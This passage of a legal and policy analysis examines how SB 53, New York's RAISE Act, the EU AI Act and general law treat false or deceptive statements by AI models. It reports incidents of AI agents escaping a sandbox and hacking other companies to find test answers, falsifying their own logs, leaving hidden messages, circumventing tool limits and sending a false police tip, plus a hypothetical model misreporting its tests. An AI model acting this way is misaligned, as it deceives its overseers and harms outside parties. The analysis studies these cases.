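By early December 2026, no decisions or fines under Article 5(1)(a) were publicly known, nor were any requests for the Court of Justice to interpret it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that enforce the ban.

The European Commission's AI Office has started to enforce other parts of the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, concerning their duties as model providers. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this. The investigation concerns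 what the agents did to other firms' systems, not what they told users.

The AI Office would usually supervise a companion app that runs on its maker's own model, while a national authority would supervise the insurance chatbot. The European Union's July amendments let the AI Office order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and keep relevant data, which could include the companion chatbot's reasoning before a plea or a lie.

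Authorities may also find other laws easier to use than Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection and platform law already strictly regulate manipulation that relies on personal data or happens on online platforms.

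## Finding what frontier AI laws require when a model deceives its developer

The EU's ban on deceptive techniques covers AI systems that distort people's decisions. A model can also deceive the company that trained it, for example by altering the logs staff use to check its work. Frontier AI laws, which regulate the companies that train the largest models, have begun to cover such deception. California's SB 53 was the first state frontier AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own.

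SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has additional duties.

### The deception clause in SB 53

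Frontier developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death after the developer loses control of a model. The deception clause does not. It applies if all of the following are true:

1. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques".
2. It uses them against its frontier developer.
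3. It does so to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
5. The manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Act doesn't define deceptive techniques. Lying to an engineer or falsifying a log would presumably count, though it is unclear, as with Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whether a single lie amounts to a technique. The clause doesn't mention what the model believes, but it is hard to apply without considering that. If a faulty tool wrongly reports that a safety test ran and the model passes this on, the developer has received false information, but the model has hardly deceived anyone.

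The words "to subvert" leave some doubt about whether failed attempts count. They could describe the purpose of the deception, so that an attempt a monitor caught within seconds would still count, or they could require the model to have succeeded. The first reading seems more natural. It is also more useful, because a developer is more likely to learn of attempts that failed.

The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers might run fewer tests that deliberately tempt models to deceive if they had to report every positive result. But it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so it would not apply if a model falsified its logs during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

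The last condition excludes the most. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
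- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The deception clause can apply even if nobody is hurt, because the model's behaviour only has to show that the risk has risen. It is the only part of the definition that covers a near miss. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late changes narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that cause harm. Press summaries tend to overlook the clause. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

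The Act doesn't specify the baseline from which the risk must have increased. The developer's published risk assessment is an obvious candidate. If a court used it, a company that had already rated its model as dangerous could argue that an incident showed no increase in risk.

### Deadlines and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't include the model's logs or reasoning.

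These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, which the office must start producing on 1 January 2027.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but the Act's penalty provision doesn't apply to them.

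The penalty is for not reporting, so a developer that reports its model's deception within 15 days has met the reporting duty. The Act doesn't require it to withdraw or retrain the model unless the developer's own safety framework commits it to doing so. Large developers have to publish such a framework and comply with it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them finds falsified logs and has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law by not reporting them, she can tell the attorney general, and the company is not allowed to punish her for it.

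### When the company makes the false statement

SB 53's rule against false statements applies to what companies say. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither prohibition covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

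A company breaks this rule only if its statement doesn't match the facts and the company either made it in bad faith or had no reasonable basis for it. This is close to a duty of honesty, with a requirement of reasonable care added. Courts have long experience judging whether people act in good faith, and the legislature wrote the rule for people and nothing similar for models.

Suppose a developer asks its model to run 40 safety tests and summarise the results. The model runs 31, reports that all 40 went well, and the developer publishes this. The published statement is false, but the developer made it in good faith. Whether it was reasonable depends on whether the developer should have checked the logs. The model's dishonesty may be a critical safety incident, and it is also part of the developer's defence.

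The distinction also matters when a company describes what its model was thinking, because the company can easily pass on the model's account of itself as fact. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and wrote that they appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September 2026 alignment assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. If the earlier statement was about catastrophic risk, the good-faith exemption would probably cover it.

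### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025. The governor signed an amendment with its final wording on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Until then, the act does not require New York developers to report anything.

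The amendment brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, with the same $500 million threshold as California. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both laws use the concepts of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. New York's definition of an incident follows California's, so whether a model deceiving its developer counts as an incident would probably depend on much the same conditions.

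MultiState's summary *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It adds that the final version of the law has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections. A developer operating in both states will have to decide within three days whether its model's behaviour counts as an incident. That is little time to establish whether a model deceived anyone, so companies may report doubtful cases or decide quickly that a case doesn't qualify.

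A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It could in principle use that power to explain what counts as a deceptive technique. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

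### The EU's code for the largest models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025 and is separate from the code on marking and labelling. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the chapter sets out one way to do so.

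The chapter covers deception before any incident happens. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the chapter lists deception as one possible cause. It also lists model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk, including tendencies to manipulate, deceive or hallucinate. Signatories must minimise the risk that a model deceives them during testing, for instance by hiding what it can do.

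A provider that signs therefore has to look for deceptive tendencies, whereas SB 53's deception clause applies only once the model has deceived its developer. But the chapter is about very large-scale risks. A model that occasionally invents a court case has a tendency to hallucinate, and its provider can still conclude that the systemic risk is acceptable. The chapter sets no limit on how often a model may say something that is false or contradicts its own information.

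The chapter's duty to report incidents depends on harm. A signatory must send its first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If a model deceived its developer without causing such harm, this would not be a serious incident, but the provider might well have to include it in its risk assessment.

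| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Must the developer report deception that harmed nobody? | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, on similar conditions | No |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
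| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The chatbot's false report under SB 53

Suppose the language model behind the insurance chatbot is large enough to count as a frontier model. The chatbot's false claim to have checked the customer's file looks deceptive, since it contradicts the log, and it happened in ordinary use, outside any evaluation. But the chatbot deceived the insurer, not the frontier developer, which is the company that trained the underlying model. The claims manager's question was the insurer's check on its own work, not part of the developer's controls or monitoring. And a skipped file in a home insurance claim doesn't demonstrate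 any increase in catastrophic risk. Three of the five conditions fail, so nobody has to report anything. The insurer and the software company would have no duty in any case, because neither is a frontier developer.

The same sentence could count if the model said it to its developer. Suppose the developer uses the model to review security alerts from its own data centre, and the model reports that it has checked an alert it never opened. The model has then deceived its developer about a control. The catastrophic-risk condition might also be met if the model did this to keep the developer from seeing the alert, and the alert concerned another copy of the model trying to gain access to the internet. If the model merely skipped a tedious task, it would lack the required purpose.

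### The actions that Anthropic reported in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

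The clearest case of a false statement is a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip to a local police department, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had not seen anyone in the area. But if the tip misled anyone, it misled the police, and SB 53's clause protects only the developer.

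| Condition | The chatbot's false report | The actions Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques | Probably met | Arguable for the police tip, unclear for the rest |
| Against its developer | Fails, since it deceived the insurer | Fails for the tip, possible for the limits on Claude's tool |
| To subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Fails | Fails for the tip, cannot be judged for the tool |
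| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Met | Met in internal use, depends on the test's design otherwise |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Fails | Probably fails, but the full records are not public |

The limits on the fetching tool come closest to fitting the clause, because they were presumably Anthropic's own controls. But a model can get around a limit without misleading anybody. It is hard to tell from Anthropic's short descriptions whether Claude concealed what it was doing, and Anthropic gave less detail than usual to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. It is also not publicly known whether a smaller model such as Haiku 4.5 exceeds the computing threshold.

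Based on the published facts, Anthropic probably had no duty to report these actions to California. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it reported them anyway. It published its account, briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved.

One of the more serious incidents in Anthropic's earlier disclosures is harder to judge. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the record of this incident, that reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. If the model internally represented its surroundings as real, the statements contradicted its own information and could mislead a monitor. If its reasoning had led it to believe them, they were a mistake. Anthropic reports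 only weak evidence that the statements may have differed from the model's internal state, and found no attempt to evade oversight. So whether the clause's first condition is met can depend on what the model believed, which is the hardest question about a model's honesty.

### The hack that California did not count

Officials have already considered whether SB 53 required a report of a major incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to find the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

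KQED explains this partly by SB 53's exception for evaluations, but that exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception may not apply.

More evidence emerged in late August, after the hearing, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation with the research group Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs to mislead a developer's monitoring is about as clear an example of deception as one could expect. If the agents did it for that purpose, the main dispute would be whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A group of agents breaking into another company without human direction is some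 evidence that it did, though the harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The accusation concerns the company's conduct and would be just as serious if every log had been accurate.

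### Do these laws regulate model honesty?

California's SB 53 is arguably the first frontier AI statute to name deception by a model. The AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques already applied, but SB 53 was new in addressing a model that misleads its own developer.

Such a clause plainly sets no standard of honesty. A model can lie to its developer about anything unrelated to controls or monitoring, and to its users about anything, without breaching SB 53. Its developer complies with the deception clause as long as it makes the required reports. Critics could also say that such a clause only requires a report after the event and that it protects overseers, not users.

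The clause covers only deception directed against the frontier developer. If a model deceived an outside evaluator or a government inspector, the developer would have to report it only if the deception was also directed against the developer and its controls. This gap is strange because the law asks large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their models.

The law can sometimes act before a model deceives its developer, so the objection that it acts only after the event needs qualifying. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A company that failed to monitor its internal agents as it had promised in its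 framework could be fined before any agent deceived it.

The best argument for the deception clause is that having to report deception gives companies a reason to look for it. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so it needs monitoring, staff who know what to look for and a way to decide what qualifies. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. On this view, lawmakers shouldn't set a standard of honesty until someone knows how often models deceive their developers, and about what.

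However, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which could weaken the incentive to look for incidents. Suppose two companies use identical agents, and one reviews every transcript while the other reviews one in a hundred. The first company will discover far more incidents and have to report more. Anthropic's first scan, for example, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth, seven months after it happened, in transcripts that the first scan had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If the fourth incident had qualified for reporting under a rule like California's, the deadline would have run from August.

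Confidential reporting makes it less risky for a company to be careful, because reporting a lot doesn't automatically make it look worse in public. Audits would help more, since an outsider could notice that a company had barely looked for problems. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack.

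It is too early to know whether the reporting duty has made developers look harder for deception. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's first annual summary could help answer this, but the law doesn't require it to list incidents of deception separately.

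## Using general law against a chatbot's false statements

A customer who wrongly believes that her insurance policy covers floods gets no help from frontier AI laws, but she can turn to older or broader laws on careless statements, reputation, unfair trading, personal data and defective products. None of these laws is specific to chatbots, and most rely on the person harmed to complain or sue.

### Negligent misrepresentation

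The customer's most direct claim in a common-law country is negligent misrepresentation. In Canada, a claimant has to show that:

1. the defendant owed her a duty of care,
2. it made a statement that was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading",
3. it made the statement negligently,
4. she reasonably relied on it, and
5. relying on it caused her a loss.

The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot answered that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

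Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page was no defence, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so an insurer that did produce its terms might do better. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

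Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Nobody established whether the chatbot had misread the bereavement page, failed to use it or never had access to it. The tribunal could decide the case on accuracy, care and loss without considering honesty.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited authority. In an email to other lawyers, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not explain what that would have involved. A company that brought records of thorough testing would give a court more to consider.

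### Defamation in the United States

Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about. A plaintiff in the United States generally has to show that a false and damaging statement about her reached someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. If she is a private person, negligence can be enough. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

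In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, for three independent reasons, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court on each of them:

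- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and he knew within 90 minutes that this accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts against errors "industry-leading".
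- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI with the first two. According to OpenAI's court filing, a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The court treated such warnings as a reason for Riehl to doubt the output and as part of the care OpenAI had taken. But the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output. The case would have been harder for OpenAI if the reader had believed it.

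OpenAI also argued that AI output is inherently probabilistic and not always factual. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* interprets this as suggesting that such output can never really count as fact. If courts accepted that view, a chatbot's answers would not be assertions in the legal sense, so a duty of accuracy or honesty would not apply to them. The Georgia court didn't need to accept it to decide the case. Goldman comments that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot", but he considers the case too weak to reveal much about future ones.

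A more recent decision leaves the effect of disclaimers unresolved. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She wrote that she couldn't assess Google's disclaimers without evidence of how they were worded, how prominent they were and who saw them. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have foreseen the false output.

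Actual malice resembles a test of honesty because it compares a statement with what the speaker knew. But the Delaware court explained that a plaintiff suing an institution must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, so what the model represented as true doesn't count. If a model contradicted an accurate biography of Starbuck in its input, he would still need to show what someone at Google knew or recklessly ignored.

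The judge accepted, for now, that the AI's statements about itself were relevant. According to Starbuck, Google's AI generated statements that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call the AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on those statements. The judge considered it possible that they were accurate, which is enough at this stage. They are weak evidence of how Google built the system, since models can generate false explanations of their own behaviour as easily as false criminal records.

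Two other cases against Google were also unresolved when last reported:

- **Wolf River Electric**, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said that they had read through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued it. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had tried to move it too late. That ruling settled where the case would continue, but not whether Google was liable.
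- **James Keene**, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI said he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". He says that Wikipedia contained no such claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026).

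Wolf River has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Keene's case is unusual because the AI named its source, a Wikipedia article. If that article was in the system's input, an investigator could compare it with the answer and show that the answer contradicted the system's own information. Keene could use this as evidence, but defamation law doesn't require it.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

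A German court has gone further than the American ones. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May for two publishing companies. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one of them together with the German word for a scam. For that search, the AI Overview above the results answered "Yes" and described subscription traps. It also linked the publishers to firms they had no connection with, although none of the web pages it cited made that link.

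The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines and hosts. Under German injunction rules, the publishers did not have to prove Google was at fault. Google had to show that most of the damaging factual claims were true, and failed. The publishers lost on the overview's statement that they worked with a debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and they had not shown it was false.

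Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to check a statement does not normally release the speaker from liability for it. The overview was self-contained and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link anyway.

The speaker's intention was irrelevant too, because the court judged the words by how a reasonable and unbiased reader would understand them. The court came closest to considering a model's beliefs when it weighed the publishers' rights against Google's freedom of expression. It gave Google's interest less weight because an opinion generated by AI does not express a conviction that anyone has formed. On this reasoning, a model's sincerity would not give its statements more protection.

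The injunction is an interim measure that allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to the journalist Connor. The ruling also does not settle the matter for Germany. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares it with a decision by a Berlin court a few days later. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, also compares it with a second decision and writes that the two took different approaches to when AI output counts as the provider's own statement.

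### Consumer protection in the EU

The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices fits the flood question better. It forbids misleading consumers about matters such as a product's main characteristics. A company breaches it by giving false information or presenting information deceptively, if this is likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to renew a policy.

In its 2015 judgment on the cable company UPC Magyarország, the Court of Justice applied these rules to a single mistake. UPC had told one Hungarian customer the wrong end date for the period his payment covered, which cost him less than €20. The Court held that one false statement to one customer could be a misleading practice. It did not matter that the mistake was unintentional, or that the customer could have found the correct date himself.

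The same reasoning applies when a chatbot makes the statement instead of an employee. The test is whether the statement is accurate and how it is likely to affect the consumer's decision. Since 2022, member states have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. National authorities can act even if no customer sues.

### The FTC's inquiries in the United States

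Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. Individuals cannot sue under section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC's priorities.

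The FTC's current priorities include AI companies. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and they don't establish that anyone broke the law.

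The request for marketing materials suggests an interest in what the companies told the public about their products. If a company advertised that its model "never makes things up" and the model invented a court case every day, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive. Each invented case would be evidence against the company's claim, whether the model had lied or made a mistake.

Section 5 can in principle also cover a chatbot's answers to customers, since statements a company makes through its website are still the company's statements. But federal law largely leaves insurance regulation to the states, so a complaint about the insurance chatbot would normally go to a state insurance regulator.

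### The accuracy principle in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering the purpose for which they use it. People can also demand that organisations correct false information about them.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. It complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that he was convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside correct details about his home town and family.

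Walters lost partly because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Under the GDPR, a person can complain about an inaccurate statement even if nobody believed it and they lost no money, although they must show some damage to claim compensation. Disclaimers also protect the company less. In May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities wrote that warnings about ChatGPT's reliability help prevent misunderstandings but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle.

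The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. It does not cover a chatbot's false statement that "our standard policy covers floods", because that describes a product. If the chatbot tells a logged-in customer "your policy covers floods", the statement arguably describes her own insurance and, if false, could be inaccurate personal data.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove negligence. In some circumstances, a court can presume a defect or order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

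The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not purely financial loss. The river damaged the customer's house, while the false answer cost her an insurance payment. That loss is purely financial, so she would probably have no claim.

Suppose the chatbot had instead told her it was safe to switch on the electricity in a flooded cellar, and she received a shock. The directive covers this kind of injury, but the manufacturer could argue that the defect lay in information, which is not a product according to the directive's recitals. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, which only carries its articles, a chatbot generates its answers, and a court might find the software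 itself defective if it regularly gave dangerous ones.

American product liability cases have so far focused on other harms. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases that accuse OpenAI of causing psychological harm, partly by reinforcing delusions. The National Law Review points out that these cases do not concern hallucinated facts.

### The mistaken answer and the lie

Suppose the customer renewed her policy because of the chatbot's answer and then paid €60,000 for flood repairs. Another insurer would have covered the repairs in full for €400 more in premiums. Her loss is €59,600, whether the chatbot misread the clause or lied to stop her from leaving.

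| Route | The mistaken answer | The lie | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Liable if the insurer was careless and she reasonably relied on the answer | The same | Accuracy, care and loss |
| Defamation | No claim, since the answer harms nobody's reputation | The same | Accuracy and harm to reputation, and in the US fault |
| EU consumer law | Breach | Breach | Accuracy and the likely effect on her decision |
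| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Could be deceptive, but mostly a matter for state insurance regulators | The same | The likely effect on reasonable consumers |
| GDPR | Possible breach if the answer concerns her own policy | The same | Accuracy and reasonable steps to correct errors |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Probably no claim | The same | A defect and the type of damage |

The law would treat a human employee differently. If a clerk at the insurer knowingly told her the same falsehood, she could sue for deceit, a separate claim in common-law countries, and the insurer would normally be responsible for what the clerk said. Deceit requires that the speaker know the statement is false or not care whether it is true. It can lead to higher damages than negligence, and a company generally can't use contract terms to escape liability for its own fraud.

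When a chatbot gives the false answers, there may be nobody whose deceit the insurer could be responsible for. If the chatbot is only part of the website, as the tribunal held in Moffatt's case, it cannot legally know anything. The Delaware court also considered only what people knew. Unless someone at the company knew about the false answers, replacing the clerk with a chatbot leaves only an ordinary case of carelessness, and deceit, the one part of this law that tests honesty, no longer applies.

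The chatbot's information can still be useful evidence. If the exclusion clause was in its input and it gave false answers mainly to customers who mentioned a competitor, a court could conclude that proper testing would have revealed the pattern. The case against the software company would be even stronger if it had rewarded the chatbot for renewals during training. If the insurer's managers read the logs, they would know that the chatbot's answers were false, and if they kept it running, the customer might have a claim for deceit after all.

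A disclaimer could also affect the two cases differently. If a line below the chat window reads "This assistant can make mistakes. Please check your policy," an insurer sued for negligence could argue that the customer should not have relied on the answer. The argument is stronger if the answer was a mistake, because few people would read "can make mistakes" as a warning that the assistant might mislead them to keep their business. No court appears to have drawn this distinction yet. Under the EU's consumer rules, the disclaimer would help the insurer less in either case, since the Court of Justice does not require customers to check what a company tells them.

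### Whether liability is enough

A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) welcomes the result in Walters's case because it encourages AI companies to work on reducing falsehoods. Developers that take reasonable care are protected, and those that don't risk having to pay damages. On this view, a separate duty of honesty is unnecessary. The customer with the flooded house needs compensation more than an explanation of the chatbot's motives. Liability for inaccuracy also covers honest mistakes, which a duty of honesty would excuse, and judges can apply it without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

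This argument works best when victims know about the falsehood, can prove it and have lost enough to make a claim worthwhile. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, spent 15 months pursuing the refund and won C$650.88. Most people would probably have given up. Suppose a company's chatbot causes 1,000 such losses a year, totalling about C$650,000, and 2% of the victims claim successfully. The company pays about C$13,000. If preventing the errors costs C$100,000, the company saves money by leaving the chatbot as it is.

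Regulators and collective lawsuits can narrow this gap where many customers lose small sums in the same way. They help less when nobody notices the loss. A customer who wrongly believes that she has flood cover may move house before a flood and never discover her mistake. Someone who loses a job offer because an AI search wrongly linked him to a crime may never find out why. No individual has a loss to take to court when a chatbot gives thousands of users slightly wrong accounts of a historical event, a cumulative harm that some researchers call careless speech.

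Liability can also encourage the wrong kind of caution. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. They would then avoid falsely accusing a small publisher, but they would also leave it out of their answers, and it would have little basis to sue over the omission.

Goldman raises a different problem with the negligence standard. The Georgia court measured OpenAI against industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets itself. A leading developer could therefore meet the standard even if the whole industry tolerated too many errors, while a smaller company with fewer resources might not.

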